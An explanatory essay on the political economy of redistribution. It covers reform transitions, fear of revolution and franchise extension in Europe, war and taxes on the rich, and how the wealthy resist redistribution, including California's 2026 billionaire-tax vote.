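Suppose a household earns 10 a year now and would earn 12 under the new system, but only 7 a year during the transition. With the usual annual discount factor of 0.9, keeping the current system is worth 100. A two-year transition followed by the higher income is worth 110.5, so the household should accept the change. With a five-year transition, the change is worth only 99.5, so the household should refuse it.

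This arithmetic explains why voters might never start the transition, but not why they would abandon it partway through. After one year of the five-year transition, the household has only four bad years left, and continuing is worth 102.8. Voters who abandon it must have become more impatient or begun to doubt that the recovery will come. Doubt seems more likely, because a temporary slump looks much like permanent failure early in a transition.

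*On the speed of economic reform*, a Bank of Finland study of post-communist countries, found that new reforms reduced growth at first, while reforms already in place increased it. In its simulations, even a fairly small risk that a later government would reverse the reforms made gradual change preferable, because a reversal wastes the sacrifices already made.

### China, Poland and Russia

China freed its prices gradually through a dual-track system, which kept the state plan and let a market grow beside it. Suppose a steelworks had to deliver 100 tonnes a year at a plan price of 50 a tonne, while other buyers would pay 90. Freeing the price completely would cost the customers under the plan an extra 4,000 a year. Under the dual-track system, they would still get their 100 tonnes at 50, and the steelworks could sell anything beyond that at the market price. The customers would lose nothing,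 and the steelworks would have a reason to produce more.

Lau, Qian and Roland showed in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* (1997) that dual-track liberalization can make an economy efficient without making anyone worse off. In a 2000 paper, they called it "reform without losers". It works only if the original plan was feasible and the state keeps enforcing that plan.

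Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, disputes the claim that China's reforms had no losers. Anyone who could buy steel at the plan price of 50 could resell it at 90, and Bramall argues that this trade created a wealthy class and much of China's present inequality. *How Reform Worked in China* describes the reforms as designed partly to suit the people in power. The reforms may have prevented elite backlash in much the same way as compensation for property owners, while greatly increasing inequality.

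Poland freed most of its prices in January 1990 and Russia did so two years later. Poland's output fell for about two years and then recovered, while Russia's shrank by around 40% over most of the decade. China's economy kept growing. In 1993, Polish voters punished the reformers for the downturn by electing former communists, who kept the market economy.

Neither rapid nor gradual reform reliably prevented violence. Poland's rapid transition was peaceful. In Russia, which also reformed rapidly, President Yeltsin unlawfully dissolved a parliament that opposed much of his economic programme, and in October 1993 sent tanks against it. The official death toll was about 150. In China, which reformed gradually, anger at officials who profited from the gap between state-set and market prices helped to fuel the protests of 1989, which the army crushed, killing hundreds of people or more.

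Economists still disagree about what to conclude from these cases about speed. McMillan (2004) argued for step-by-step reform in *Avoid Hubris and other lessons for reformers*, part of a debate in an International Monetary Fund magazine. His opponent, Oleh Havrylyshyn, counted nine rapid reformers among the post-communist countries and judged that eight had done very well. The count depends partly on whether Russia is treated as a rapid reformer or as a country that abandoned rapid reform halfway. Countries with better prospects may also have found it easier to move fast.

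China and Russia also had very different starting points. Most Chinese workers were farmers when reform began, so new businesses could hire them without closing state factories. Most Russians already worked for the state. China's government could also still enforce its plan. The Soviet state had collapsed before Russia freed its prices, so a dual-track system may not have been possible in Russia.

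These countries were also privatizing state property, and many people who had run the old system became richer as a result. A landowner who stands to lose an estate to poorer farmers has far more reason to resist than they did, whether the transfer takes one year or twenty.

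## Did fear of revolution lead elites to reform?

Elites' fear of revolution is hard to measure, especially when reform succeeds in preventing one. If a government extends the vote and no revolution follows, the concession may have worked, or there may never have been much danger. Researchers have therefore looked for events that would frighten an elite without giving it any other reason to reform, such as an uprising in a neighbouring country.

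### Revolutions in other countries

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in one part of Europe to measure the threat of revolution elsewhere, because a revolt abroad might encourage discontented people at home and alarm their rulers. They counted 42 occasions between 1820 and 1938 when rival armed groups with substantial popular support each controlled part of a state for at least a month. Their main tests compare the 16 largest with the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries and with the dates of suffrage reforms in up to 21 countries.

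Each additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75%. If a country normally had a 4% chance of reform in any year, one revolution abroad would raise it to about 7%, and three to about 18%. So a single revolution rarely led a given country to reform, but a wave of revolutions like that of 1848 could.

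Nearby revolutions had a larger effect. Aidt and Jensen estimate that a revolution 500 kilometres away added about 2.4 points to the franchise, while one 1,500 kilometres away added about 0.5. The effect was also weaker in more unequal countries, as the Acemoglu-Robinson model predicts if the rich there would lose more from democracy than from repression. However, income data for the period are poor and cover only some of the countries.

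The main weakness is that the revolutions came in a few clusters, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other events across Europe. When Aidt and Jensen controlled for each year separately, the estimated effect shrank slightly and became only marginally significant. The dates also fit some reforms better than others. The Danish king promised reform on 18 March 1848, less than a month after revolution broke out in Paris. But Denmark announced its 1915 reform three days before the Portuguese rising that counts as that year's revolution, and the process behind Britain's 1918 reform began in 1912.

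Aidt and Jensen also acknowledge that revolutions abroad might have led to reform by strengthening reformers within the elite. A politician who already wanted a wider franchise could use the news from Paris to persuade reluctant colleagues, even if he did not fear revolution himself.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Britain's first major suffrage reform allows a closer test. Before 1832, at most 3% of the English population could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament. The Whigs, led by Earl Grey, wanted to give the vote to more property owners and move seats to the cities, and the Tories opposed them. In March 1831 the Whigs' bill survived a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301, and Grey asked the king for an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs and a few allied Radicals increased their share of English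 seats from 43% to 57%.

Between this election and the previous one, farm labourers had rioted across much of southern and eastern England. They burned haystacks, demanded money from farmers and smashed threshing machines. They also sent threatening letters, many signed with the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find where threshing machines had spread. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. To test whether the machines caused the riots, they compared parishes with different soils. The machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers tended to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soils had more machines and more riots in 1830–32,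 but no more unrest than other parishes before then.

The link was about a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze animals. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, telling the American Economic Association that the important question is why the forest was dry. The size of the effect is uncertain because the advertisements used as records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the advertisements showed machines in only 36 of those parishes.

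*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) then examined whether the riots changed how nearby constituencies voted. Each riot within ten kilometres was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the Whigs' share of seats, after allowing for earlier results. The average constituency had 9.5 such riots, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points, or a third of the Whigs' total gain. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the total gain to the riots, more than their own figures support.

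They also used travel time from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where the riots began, to predict how many riots each constituency would have. This method gives an effect five times as large, enough to account for more than the whole Whig gain, but it is less reliable because distance from Sevenoaks is closely correlated with other features of English geography. The simpler estimate is more convincing because riots near a constituency did not predict its results in 1826 or 1830, before most of the violence, and riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect.

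The rioters were not demanding the vote, and the Reform Act did not give it to them. Aidt and Franck argue that voters feared an alliance between angry labourers and middle-class radicals, and hoped to prevent it by satisfying the middle class. The Whigs also punished the rioters severely, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The Whigs did better in counties with harsher sentences, so some voters may have been rewarding the government for restoring order. However, controlling for the sentences did not weaken the estimated effect of the riots.

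Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines the Reform Bill's one-vote victory in March 1831 and finds that violent unrest in towns had some influence on members, but rural unrest had none. Peaceful campaigning also mattered, and some members supported the bill because their county would gain seats.

Despite the election result, the House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. It gave way only after unrest in the industrial towns in May 1832 and the king's promise to appoint new lords if necessary. The Whig leaders had wanted reform before the riots began, so fear better explains why the bill passed in 1832 than why they proposed it.

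The Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the English population, but most of the people who would have gained from redistribution still couldn't vote. *Democratization and the Size of Government*, which covers Western Europe from 1820 to 1913, finds that government spending per person rose as the franchise widened. Tax revenue per person tended to fall at first and rise later, though the wider franchise may not have caused this. An elite could evidently extend the vote for decades without giving up much money.

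### The Bolshevik revolution and social policy

The Russian Revolution of 1917 gave European elites a much more direct reason to worry about their property. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue that the revolution led these elites to shorten working hours and expand social benefits. It showed workers elsewhere that they could win. Comintern, the international communist organisation that the Bolsheviks founded in March 1919, then offered labour movements support and a common strategy. Employers and politicians began to see strikes as possible preparations for revolution.

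Rasmussen and Knutsen used Norwegian archives to trace elites' fear of revolution. Norway's Labour Party joined the Comintern in 1919, and parliament passed an eight-hour day law the same year. Rasmussen and Knutsen also compared countries, using representation at the Comintern's first meeting as one sign of a credible revolutionary threat. Countries facing a greater threat expanded social policy more, and some differences lasted for decades.

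In the Acemoglu-Robinson model, benefits granted during a brief revolutionary scare should disappear when the scare ends. Rasmussen and Knutsen link the lasting effects to the communist parties that the Comintern helped create, which sustained some of the threat of revolution.

A serious problem with the cross-country comparison is that a strong, radical labour movement made a country more likely to have a representative in Moscow but could also win shorter hours through ordinary strikes and elections. Many delegates already lived in Russia, so their presence is a poor measure of the danger of revolution in their home countries. The Norwegian archives are stronger evidence because they record what elites believed at the time, though Norway may not be typical.

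### Russia's reforms of the 1860s

Tsar Alexander II told the Moscow nobility in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for the serfs to abolish it from below. He freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs in 1861. If he acted out of fear of revolution, the reform should at least have reduced unrest.

Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015) found in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* that after Russia's 1861 emancipation, unrest rose sharply among former serfs relative to peasants on state and royal land, whom the reform did not cover. A general rise in discontent across Russia would not explain this difference.

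When Russia emancipated its serfs in 1861, many received less land than they had farmed before and had to pay for it over 49 years. The state had few officials of its own in the countryside, so local nobles had great influence over how it carried out the reform. Finkel and colleagues conclude that peasants rebelled because the reform disappointed them and because they now thought collective action might win them more. This explanation resembles Tocqueville's account of France but has better evidence behind it.

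In 1864 the Russian government created zemstvos, elected local assemblies that could levy taxes and run schools and clinics. It fixed in advance how many seats in each district would go to peasants and how many to landowners and townspeople. Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger (2018) found in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* that peasants received a smaller share of the seats in districts where they had rebelled more often in the preceding decade.

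The Acemoglu-Robinson model predicts this result, because peasants who frequently rebel can expect further concessions even without representation. The result therefore only seems to contradict the idea that elites share power out of fear.

The model also requires landlords to make those concessions, but Dower and colleagues found that later redistribution did not follow the pattern the model implies. A simpler explanation is that officials did not want to give seats to peasants they considered dangerous. Because the records of unrest are incomplete, Dower and colleagues used the history of serfdom and religious divisions to predict where peasants would rebel. But serfdom may also have affected representation directly, by leaving local nobles more powerful.

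### Bismarck's insurance and his ban on socialists

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, combined concessions with repression. In 1878, after two attempts to assassinate the emperor, he persuaded the Reichstag, the national parliament, to ban socialist associations, meetings and newspapers. Social Democrats could still stand for election, but the police expelled hundreds of activists from their home cities.

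Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. He hoped workers who relied on the state for a pension would not want to overthrow it. He told the Reichstag in 1884 that even the modest social reforms so far would not exist without widespread fear of the Social Democrats. His statement is unusually direct evidence of motive, although he was also defending his policy to members who disliked it.

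The strategy failed to weaken the socialists. Their share of the vote fell from 7.6% in 1878 to 6.1% in 1881, but reached 19.7% in 1890, the year the Reichstag let the ban lapse. The insurance survived Bismarck, the empire and two world wars. It was intended to keep workers away from the party, but it helped the party to build an organisation, because workers elected most of the board members of many sickness funds, which gave Social Democrats paid posts and administrative experience.

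Bismarck's insurance redistributed only modestly. Workers paid two thirds of the contributions for sickness insurance and half of the contributions for pensions, which the state also subsidized. Old-age pensions began at 70, an age many workers did not reach. Bismarck also did not give up any power. German men could already vote in Reichstag elections, but the chancellor answered to the emperor.

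### The Stinnes-Legien agreement

German employers conceded far more in November 1918. Germany had lost the war, the emperor had abdicated, and councils of workers and soldiers had taken over many cities. On 15 November, six days after the revolution reached Berlin, employers' leaders signed the Stinnes-Legien Agreement with the trade unions. Hugo Stinnes was a coal and steel magnate, and Carl Legien led the socialist unions.

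The employers recognised the unions as the workers' representatives, agreed to bargain with them collectively and stopped supporting the rival unions that companies had set up. They also accepted an eight-hour day with no loss of pay, which they had resisted for decades. In return, the employers gained a partner that opposed the immediate nationalisation of industry. The union leaders wanted an orderly return to peacetime production and feared losing members to the revolutionary councils.

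Employers had motives besides fear of revolution. Talks had begun in October, before the revolution, and employers wanted the unions' help in escaping wartime state controls. But the revolution made employers willing to concede much more.

The employers had secured a side understanding that the eight-hour day would become permanent only if other industrial countries adopted it too. By late 1923 the government had put down several communist risings, and hyperinflation had wiped out the unions' funds. Employers in heavy industry demanded longer hours, and in December the government issued a decree that allowed many exceptions to the eight-hour limit. Many steelworkers returned to twelve-hour shifts. In January 1924 the main union federation left the joint committee with employers. In a union survey that May, more than half of workers reported working over 48 hours a week.

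Collective agreements kept their legal force until the Nazis destroyed the unions in 1933. But the reversal on hours closely fits the commitment problem, because employers broke their promise once workers could no longer punish them for it. The eight-hour day depended on the unions' strength in each industry, whereas Bismarck's insurance had its own funds and staff, and millions of contributors who expected to be paid.

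### War and taxes on the rich

The concessions of 1917–20 also followed the largest war Europe had yet fought. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of twenty countries over two centuries, that mass warfare was the main reason governments taxed the rich heavily. When a state conscripts millions of men, poorer families risk their sons' lives while owners of capital may profit from war production. Voters then demand that the rich make an equal sacrifice, as campaigners in several countries did when they called for the "conscription of wealth".

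The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Britain's rose from about 8% to more than 50% over the First World War. Top rates rose much less on average in countries that did not mobilise mass armies. Scheve and Stasavage found little evidence that extending the vote was enough to raise top rates, which is further evidence against Meltzer and Richard's prediction that taxes rise when poorer people gain the vote.

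Governments at war also need money, which could explain some of the increase. But it does not explain why the rich paid so much of the revenue, since governments could have borrowed more or raised taxes on ordinary goods, as they had in many earlier wars.

Aidt and Jensen also found that being at war was associated with a rise of three to four percentage points in the franchise, about twice the effect of a revolution abroad. However, war did not reliably predict when countries passed major reforms.

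The order of events helps to separate fear of revolution from the effects of war. The United States raised its top income tax rate to 67% in early October 1917, a month before the Bolsheviks seized power. Few Americans expected a revolution at home, so the cost of the war and demands for equal sacrifice explain this increase better than fear does. Norway introduced the eight-hour day even though it had stayed neutral, which is hard to attribute to mass mobilisation. France fits both explanations, because its right-dominated parliament raised the top rate to 50% in June 1920, after enormous war losses but also just after a general strike.

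The two explanations also predict different kinds of policy. An elite afraid of revolt should direct benefits to the people most able to rebel, such as miners and factory workers in large cities. Voters who want equal sacrifice should care more about who pays, and should single out people who profited from the war. Fear may therefore explain many of the extensions of the vote and social benefits, while war may explain the highest taxes.

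A better test would compare countries that had strong revolutionary movements with countries that had weak ones, first among neutral countries and then among those that fought. If fear of revolution raised taxes on the rich, top rates should have risen more where the movement was stronger, in both groups. If wartime sacrifice raised them, top rates should have risen more in countries that mobilised, even where revolution was unlikely. Defeated countries are the least useful here because mass war created the revolutionary threat there. In Russia and Germany, the revolutions succeeded largely because soldiers and sailors refused to defend the old order.

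## How do the wealthy resist redistribution without violence?

Most wealthy opponents of redistribution can resist it legally by paying for campaigns and lawsuits, moving their money abroad or refusing to invest. They can do this even when nobody fears a revolution, so in rich democracies these methods matter far more than force.

### Political spending and vetoes

A tax on a few very rich people gives each of them a strong reason to fight it, while the millions who would benefit each have only a weak reason to defend it. Suppose a tax would take 1 billion from each of 100 families and pay 1,000 to each of 100 million people. If a family spends 10 million opposing the tax, it needs to raise the chance of defeat by only one percentage point to break even. A beneficiary who gives 10 to support the tax would also need to change that chance by one percentage point, but a gift that small cannot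 do so.

Opponents also need to win at only one stage. If a measure has an 80% chance of getting past each of two legislative chambers, a president and a court, its chance of getting past all four is 41%. In 1895 the United States Supreme Court struck down a 2% tax on incomes above $4,000. Congress could not bring back a general income tax until the states ratified a constitutional amendment in 1913.

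Britain's great landowners could veto legislation themselves because they sat in the House of Lords. In April 1909 David Lloyd George, the Liberal chancellor, proposed the People's Budget to pay for battleships and the new state pensions. It raised income tax and death duties, and added a supertax on the largest incomes and a 20% tax on any rise in land value that the owner had done nothing to create. The land taxes were light, but they required the state to value every plot in the country, and landowners expected heavier taxes to follow.

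The Lords rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75 in November 1909, breaking a long convention against doing so. The Liberals lost more than 100 seats in the election that followed but stayed in office with Irish and Labour support, and the Lords passed the budget in April 1910. The government then set out to remove the Lords' veto. After a second election and a threat to create hundreds of new lords, the Lords gave way by 131 votes to 114. Under the Parliament Act 1911, they could delay a money bill by only a month and most other bills by about two years.

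The Lords delayed the budget by about five months and permanently lost their veto over taxation. But the landowners did eventually get rid of the taxes they most disliked. The land taxes raised little and cost a great deal to administer, and Lloyd George's own government repealed them in 1920, though it kept the supertax.

### Why governments depend on investors

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in politics even when it doesn't lobby. Owners and managers decide how many people to hire and what to build, but voters blame the government if jobs disappear. A government can forbid companies to do things but can't easily order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom added that unwelcome policies are punished automatically, because businesses cut investment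 without anyone having to organise it.

This explains why governments worry about business confidence, but not why some tax so much more than others. Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein's *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) found that the answer depends on the type of tax and on when owners learn of it.

Suppose a company can buy a machine for 100 that will bring in 110 next year. The government taxes profits at 40% but lets the company deduct the whole cost of the machine immediately. The deduction saves 40 in tax this year, so the machine costs the company 60 after tax. Next year the company keeps 66 of the 110. Its return is 10%, the same as without the tax. Such a tax falls on the profits that owners take out to spend, and the government can redistribute the revenue without discouraging investment.

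Now suppose the tax is due to start next year. The company gets no deduction today, so it pays 100 for the machine and keeps only 66. Its owners would do better to take their profits out while they are still untaxed. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that a government could choose almost any division of consumption between workers and owners once the right taxes were in place, but that investment would fall while owners waited for those taxes to start. Their model describes a closed economy, so it does not cover capital flight.

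Two other taxes largely avoid this dependence. A tax on the value of bare land doesn't reduce the amount of land. After a one-time tax on existing wealth, owners gain nothing by changing their behaviour, provided they did not expect the tax and believe it will never be repeated. The second condition poses a commitment problem, because a government that has collected such a tax once will be tempted to collect it again.

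### France, 1981–83

François Mitterrand became president of France in May 1981, and owners had plenty of warning of his programme. His government raised the minimum wage and family benefits, gave workers a fifth week of paid holiday, and introduced an annual wealth tax. It also nationalised most large banks and several of the biggest industrial groups, after the Constitutional Council made it increase the compensation for shareholders.

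Money began leaving France as soon as Mitterrand won. The government tightened exchange controls and, by March 1983, had devalued the franc three times. It then had to choose between leaving the European Monetary System, which linked the franc to the German mark, and reducing demand at home. It stayed in the system, raised taxes, cut spending and strictly limited how much money French tourists could take abroad.

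Capital flight made the crisis worse but probably did not cause it alone. France was expanding its economy while its trading partners were in recession, so much of the extra spending went on imports. French inflation was also more than twice as high as West Germany's in 1982. The imports and inflation would have put pressure on a fixed exchange rate even if wealthy families had kept their money in France.

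The government gave up its economic expansion but kept some of its redistribution. French workers still have the fifth week of holiday. The conservatives began selling the nationalised companies in 1986 and abolished the wealth tax, which the Socialists restored when they returned to power. In 2018 President Macron replaced it with a tax on real estate alone, which owners cannot move abroad.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

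Swedish trade unions proposed a much larger transfer of property, spread over decades. Their wage policy kept pay similar across companies, which held down wages at the most profitable ones and left extra profits for the owners. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, the main federation of manual workers' unions, proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year to union-controlled funds. The companies would keep the money to invest, but the existing owners would gradually lose control.

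If a company's annual profit were 10% of the value of its shares, it would issue new shares equal to 2% of its existing shares each year. The original owners' stake would fall to half after 35 years, or after about 18 years if the profit were 20%.

Owners opposed the plan despite its slow pace because they could see its eventual result. Employers' organisations paid for a huge publicity campaign, and on 4 October 1983 about 75,000 people, many of them owners of small firms, marched through Stockholm. That December, the Social Democratic government passed a much weaker law, which created five funds to buy shares on the stock market with money from taxes on profits and payrolls. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and payments into the funds would stop after 1990. A centre-right government elected in 1991 abolished the funds and gave much of their money to research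 foundations. The Social Democrats returned to office in 1994 and did not revive the funds.

The business campaign was only partly responsible for the funds' defeat. Many union members had never been enthusiastic about the funds, and most voters opposed them. Share prices rose strongly during the 1980s, so the weakened version evidently did not frighten investors. Sweden also kept some of the highest taxes in the world throughout the dispute. Its business owners had tolerated heavy income taxes for decades but fought hard to keep control of their companies.

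### California's votes of November 2026

Californians made a similar distinction on 3 November 2026, when they rejected a tax on billionaires' wealth and kept a tax on high incomes.

California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. It excluded most real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. Ninety per cent of the money would have gone to health care, according to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, proposed the measure to replace federal funding the state was losing.

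Supporters argued that about 200 people held $2 trillion, most of which would never otherwise be taxed, and that the measure would raise $100 billion. That figure is exactly 5% of $2 trillion, so it makes no allowance for exempt assets or avoidance. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected the measure to raise tens of billions of dollars over several years.

Opponents objected to using temporary revenue for health care, which has to be paid for every year. They also warned that rich people would leave and income tax revenue would fall, citing a study by Stanford economists that put the cost at $25 billion. The Legislative Analyst thought the loss of income tax would probably be less than $1 billion a year. At that rate, it would take more than 25 years to lose $25 billion, even if the wealth tax raised nothing. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many billionaires would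 leave for good and how much tax they would otherwise have paid.

Opponents also objected to the tax's design. InvestmentNews' *California's billionaire tax would cost more than 5%, warns think tank* (2026) reported the Tax Foundation's argument that the rules for valuing voting shares could push some founders' bills far above 5%. Opponents also noted that the legislature could amend the measure without another public vote, and predicted that it would extend the tax to ordinary savers. Supporters replied that the tax could apply only to billionaires. Billionaires still had some reason to doubt that the tax would be levied only once, since a later government could face the same shortage of money.

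The residence date was meant to stop people from escaping the tax by moving during the campaign. In *Billionaire Tax Explained*, the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge to this rule. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, were among the billionaires who began cutting ties with the state in anticipation of the tax, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, and arranged with Meta for help paying the tax without losing his ownership stake.

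Billionaires also placed two rival measures on the ballot. The more important was Proposition 42, which amends the state constitution to prohibit new state taxes on business interests, intellectual property and financial assets. The California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes* explains that it would also void any conflicting measure on the same ballot that received fewer votes. Proposition 40 could therefore have won a majority and still failed. This was a real possibility in September, when a poll found that 52% of likely voters favoured the tax but also found support for both rival measures (LAist, *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll*, 2026).

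Voters rejected the tax, with 52.8% against and 47.2% in favour when the Associated Press called the result on 9 November, as Hwang (2026) reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. By 20 November the share against was about 52%. Proposition 42 passed narrowly, with 51.3% in favour and about 96% of votes counted on 13 November, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) and Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026). The state is due to certify the final counts by 11 December.

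Voters also approved Proposition 3, which makes permanent a temporary tax increase on individual incomes above about $371,000. It preserves $5 billion to $15 billion a year for schools and other services. Within about ten years, it could raise as much as supporters of the billionaire tax hoped that tax would. Proposition 3 faced little organised opposition, according to *Amid 'Billionaire' Tax Battles, California 'Millionaire' Tax Extension Faces Few Foes* (Paviour, 2026). In the same election, Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's adopted higher rates for higher incomes (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026).

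### What the money may have bought

Opponents of the billionaire tax spent about $378 million, more than ten times as much as its supporters. Brin alone gave more than $100 million. Supporters put his fortune at nearly $300 billion, which implies a tax bill of almost $15 billion if he was liable. A $100 million donation would have been financially worthwhile if it raised the chance of the tax being defeated by 0.7 percentage points.

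Polls moved in the direction the donors wanted. The Public Policy Institute of California found likely voters 52% to 46% in favour in early September and 52% to 46% against in mid-October, according to Main Street Independent's *PPIC poll shows 52% of likely voters opposing Proposition 40* (2026). But support was already close to its final level in a late-September poll for NBC, which had 48% in favour, 38% against and 14% undecided, according to Political Wire's *Voters Back a Billionaire Tax, but Falls Short of Majority* (2026). That would mean the undecided voters went almost entirely to the opponents. Voters who are unsure about a ballot measure often end up voting no, with or without an expensive campaign.

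Opposition to the tax from Governor Gavin Newsom, the largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood also influenced voters, though the advertising helped them hear about it. Four years earlier, Californians had rejected a new tax on incomes above $2 million that Newsom also opposed, even though the ride-hailing company Lyft had spent more than $40 million supporting it.

Nobody can observe how the election would have gone without the spending. In *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006), the economist Thomas Stratmann estimated the effect of campaign spending by comparing parts of California that had seen different amounts of television advertising about the same measures. He found that advertising on both sides changed votes. A similar study of the 2026 vote would be much better evidence than the polls. The $378 million could plausibly have moved the two or three points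 that decided the result, but there is not yet enough evidence to say that it did.

The effect of the money is clearer for Proposition 42. Billionaires put it on the ballot and provided most of the $159 million behind it, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Without them, voters would have had no such measure to consider. The union plans to try again in 2028, but legislators cannot override Proposition 42, so the union would also have to persuade voters to undo the ban. The measure also restricts retroactive taxes, which makes it harder to set an earlier residence date so that people cannot escape a tax by leaving.

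The votes also fit poorly with Meltzer and Richard's model, in which people vote according to what they would gain. Only about 200 people would have paid the tax, yet roughly half of voters with household incomes under $100,000 opposed it. Some may have expected to lose services if the rich left. About seven in ten voters aged 65 or over opposed the tax, after a campaign told them their retirement savings were at risk.

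### How many wealthy people leave?

The best evidence on migration comes from tax records that follow the same people over time. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen et al., 2024) uses such records from Denmark and Sweden to study wealth tax changes, including Sweden's abolition of its tax in 2007. It compares people rich enough to be affected with slightly less wealthy people who were not. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run.

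When a wealthy business owner emigrated, employment at the owner's companies fell by about a third. But so few people left that the estimated effect of a one-point tax increase on national employment was only about 0.02%.

Norway is often cited as a warning. After it raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% in 2022, the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* counted more than 30 very rich people who had moved abroad that year, more than in the previous thirteen years combined. But this count doesn't show how many would have left anyway, and Norway had also raised its tax on dividends. The government responded by tightening its exit tax, which applies to gains people made while living in Norway.

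People with very high incomes rarely move even between American states, which is much easier than emigrating. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite*, Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016) used thirteen years of tax returns from everyone earning at least $1 million and found that 2.4% of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the general population. People with such high incomes tend to have families, businesses and contacts where they live.

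Billionaires may be more mobile. In *Taxing Billionaires* (2023), Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson tracked the 400 richest Americans after a 2001 change in federal law made state estate taxes an extra cost. About a fifth of those living in states with an estate tax had moved to a state without one by 2010. Moretti and Wilson still calculated that most states would collect more from an estate tax than they would lose in income tax from billionaires who left.

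People who stay can also reduce what they pay. In *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners*, Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu studied California's 2012 income tax increase, which Proposition 3 has now made permanent. An additional 0.8% of taxpayers in the new top bracket left the state the next year. The larger response came from those who stayed and reported less income. Together these responses cost the state about 45% of the expected extra revenue in the first year. Some taxpayers may only have moved income between years, because federal taxes rose at the same time.

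None of these studies covers a one-time tax of 5%. If billionaires were certain it would never be repeated, it would be roughly like an annual tax of 0.25% over twenty years. If they expected another every four years, it would be more like 1.25% a year, and the Scandinavian estimate would imply that about 2.5% of them would leave. California could well lose more, since Nevada is closer to California than Switzerland is to Scandinavia. The opponents were right that a state so dependent on a few taxpayers was taking a risk, but most of this evidence suggests that the state would lose some revenue, not that the tax would cost more than it raised.

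### How much democracy redistributes

These forms of resistance may help explain why democracy reduces inequality less than theories of franchise extension imply. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson (2015), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, compared countries before and after they became democratic, using data from 1960 to 2010. They found that democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16% in the long run, for example from 20% of income to about 23%. Yet they found no consistent effect on inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

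Part of the problem may be poor data, since many countries measured inequality rarely and in different ways. But the paper also gives reasons why higher taxes might not reduce inequality. Elites who lose their formal power can spend more on lobbying and influencing parties. The middle class may direct much of the new spending to itself. Democracy can also open up occupations and markets that the old rulers had closed, which lets some people grow much richer than others. The paper found some evidence that inequality rose after democratisation in countries with very concentrated landownership, as one would expect if landlords kept control by other means, but this evidence was too fragile to be conclusive.

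## When has redistribution led to coups and civil wars?

Some opponents of redistribution can use military force as well as legal challenges. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, an elite stages a coup when it expects to lose less from the disorder than from taxes under democracy. Elites have overthrown governments to protect their property, but most democratic collapses in recent decades had other causes.

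### How common these coups are

Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined every breakdown of democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two widely used datasets and wrote a short history of who brought down each government and why. They called a breakdown an "elite reaction" if elites tried to oust a government that relied on poorer groups and was actively redistributing assets or income, or if elites restricted political competition to keep openly redistributive parties out of office.

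One dataset classifies each country as a democracy or a dictatorship. Four of its 19 breakdowns (21%) were elite reactions. The other, Polity, scores countries from −10 to 10, and a score of 6 or more usually counts as democratic. Eight of its 20 breakdowns (40%) were elite reactions. In Bolivia in 1980, for example, a right-wing general seized power after a left-wing candidate won an election, during a bitter conflict with the miners' unions.

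A few of the other breakdowns also involved redistribution, but the people who seized power were promising more of it. Jerry Rawlings, for example, overthrew Ghana's elected government in 1981 with the support of unions and radical students. Most of the other breakdowns had little to do with conflict between rich and poor. When Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed the congress in 1992, most poor Peruvians supported him and some business leaders objected.

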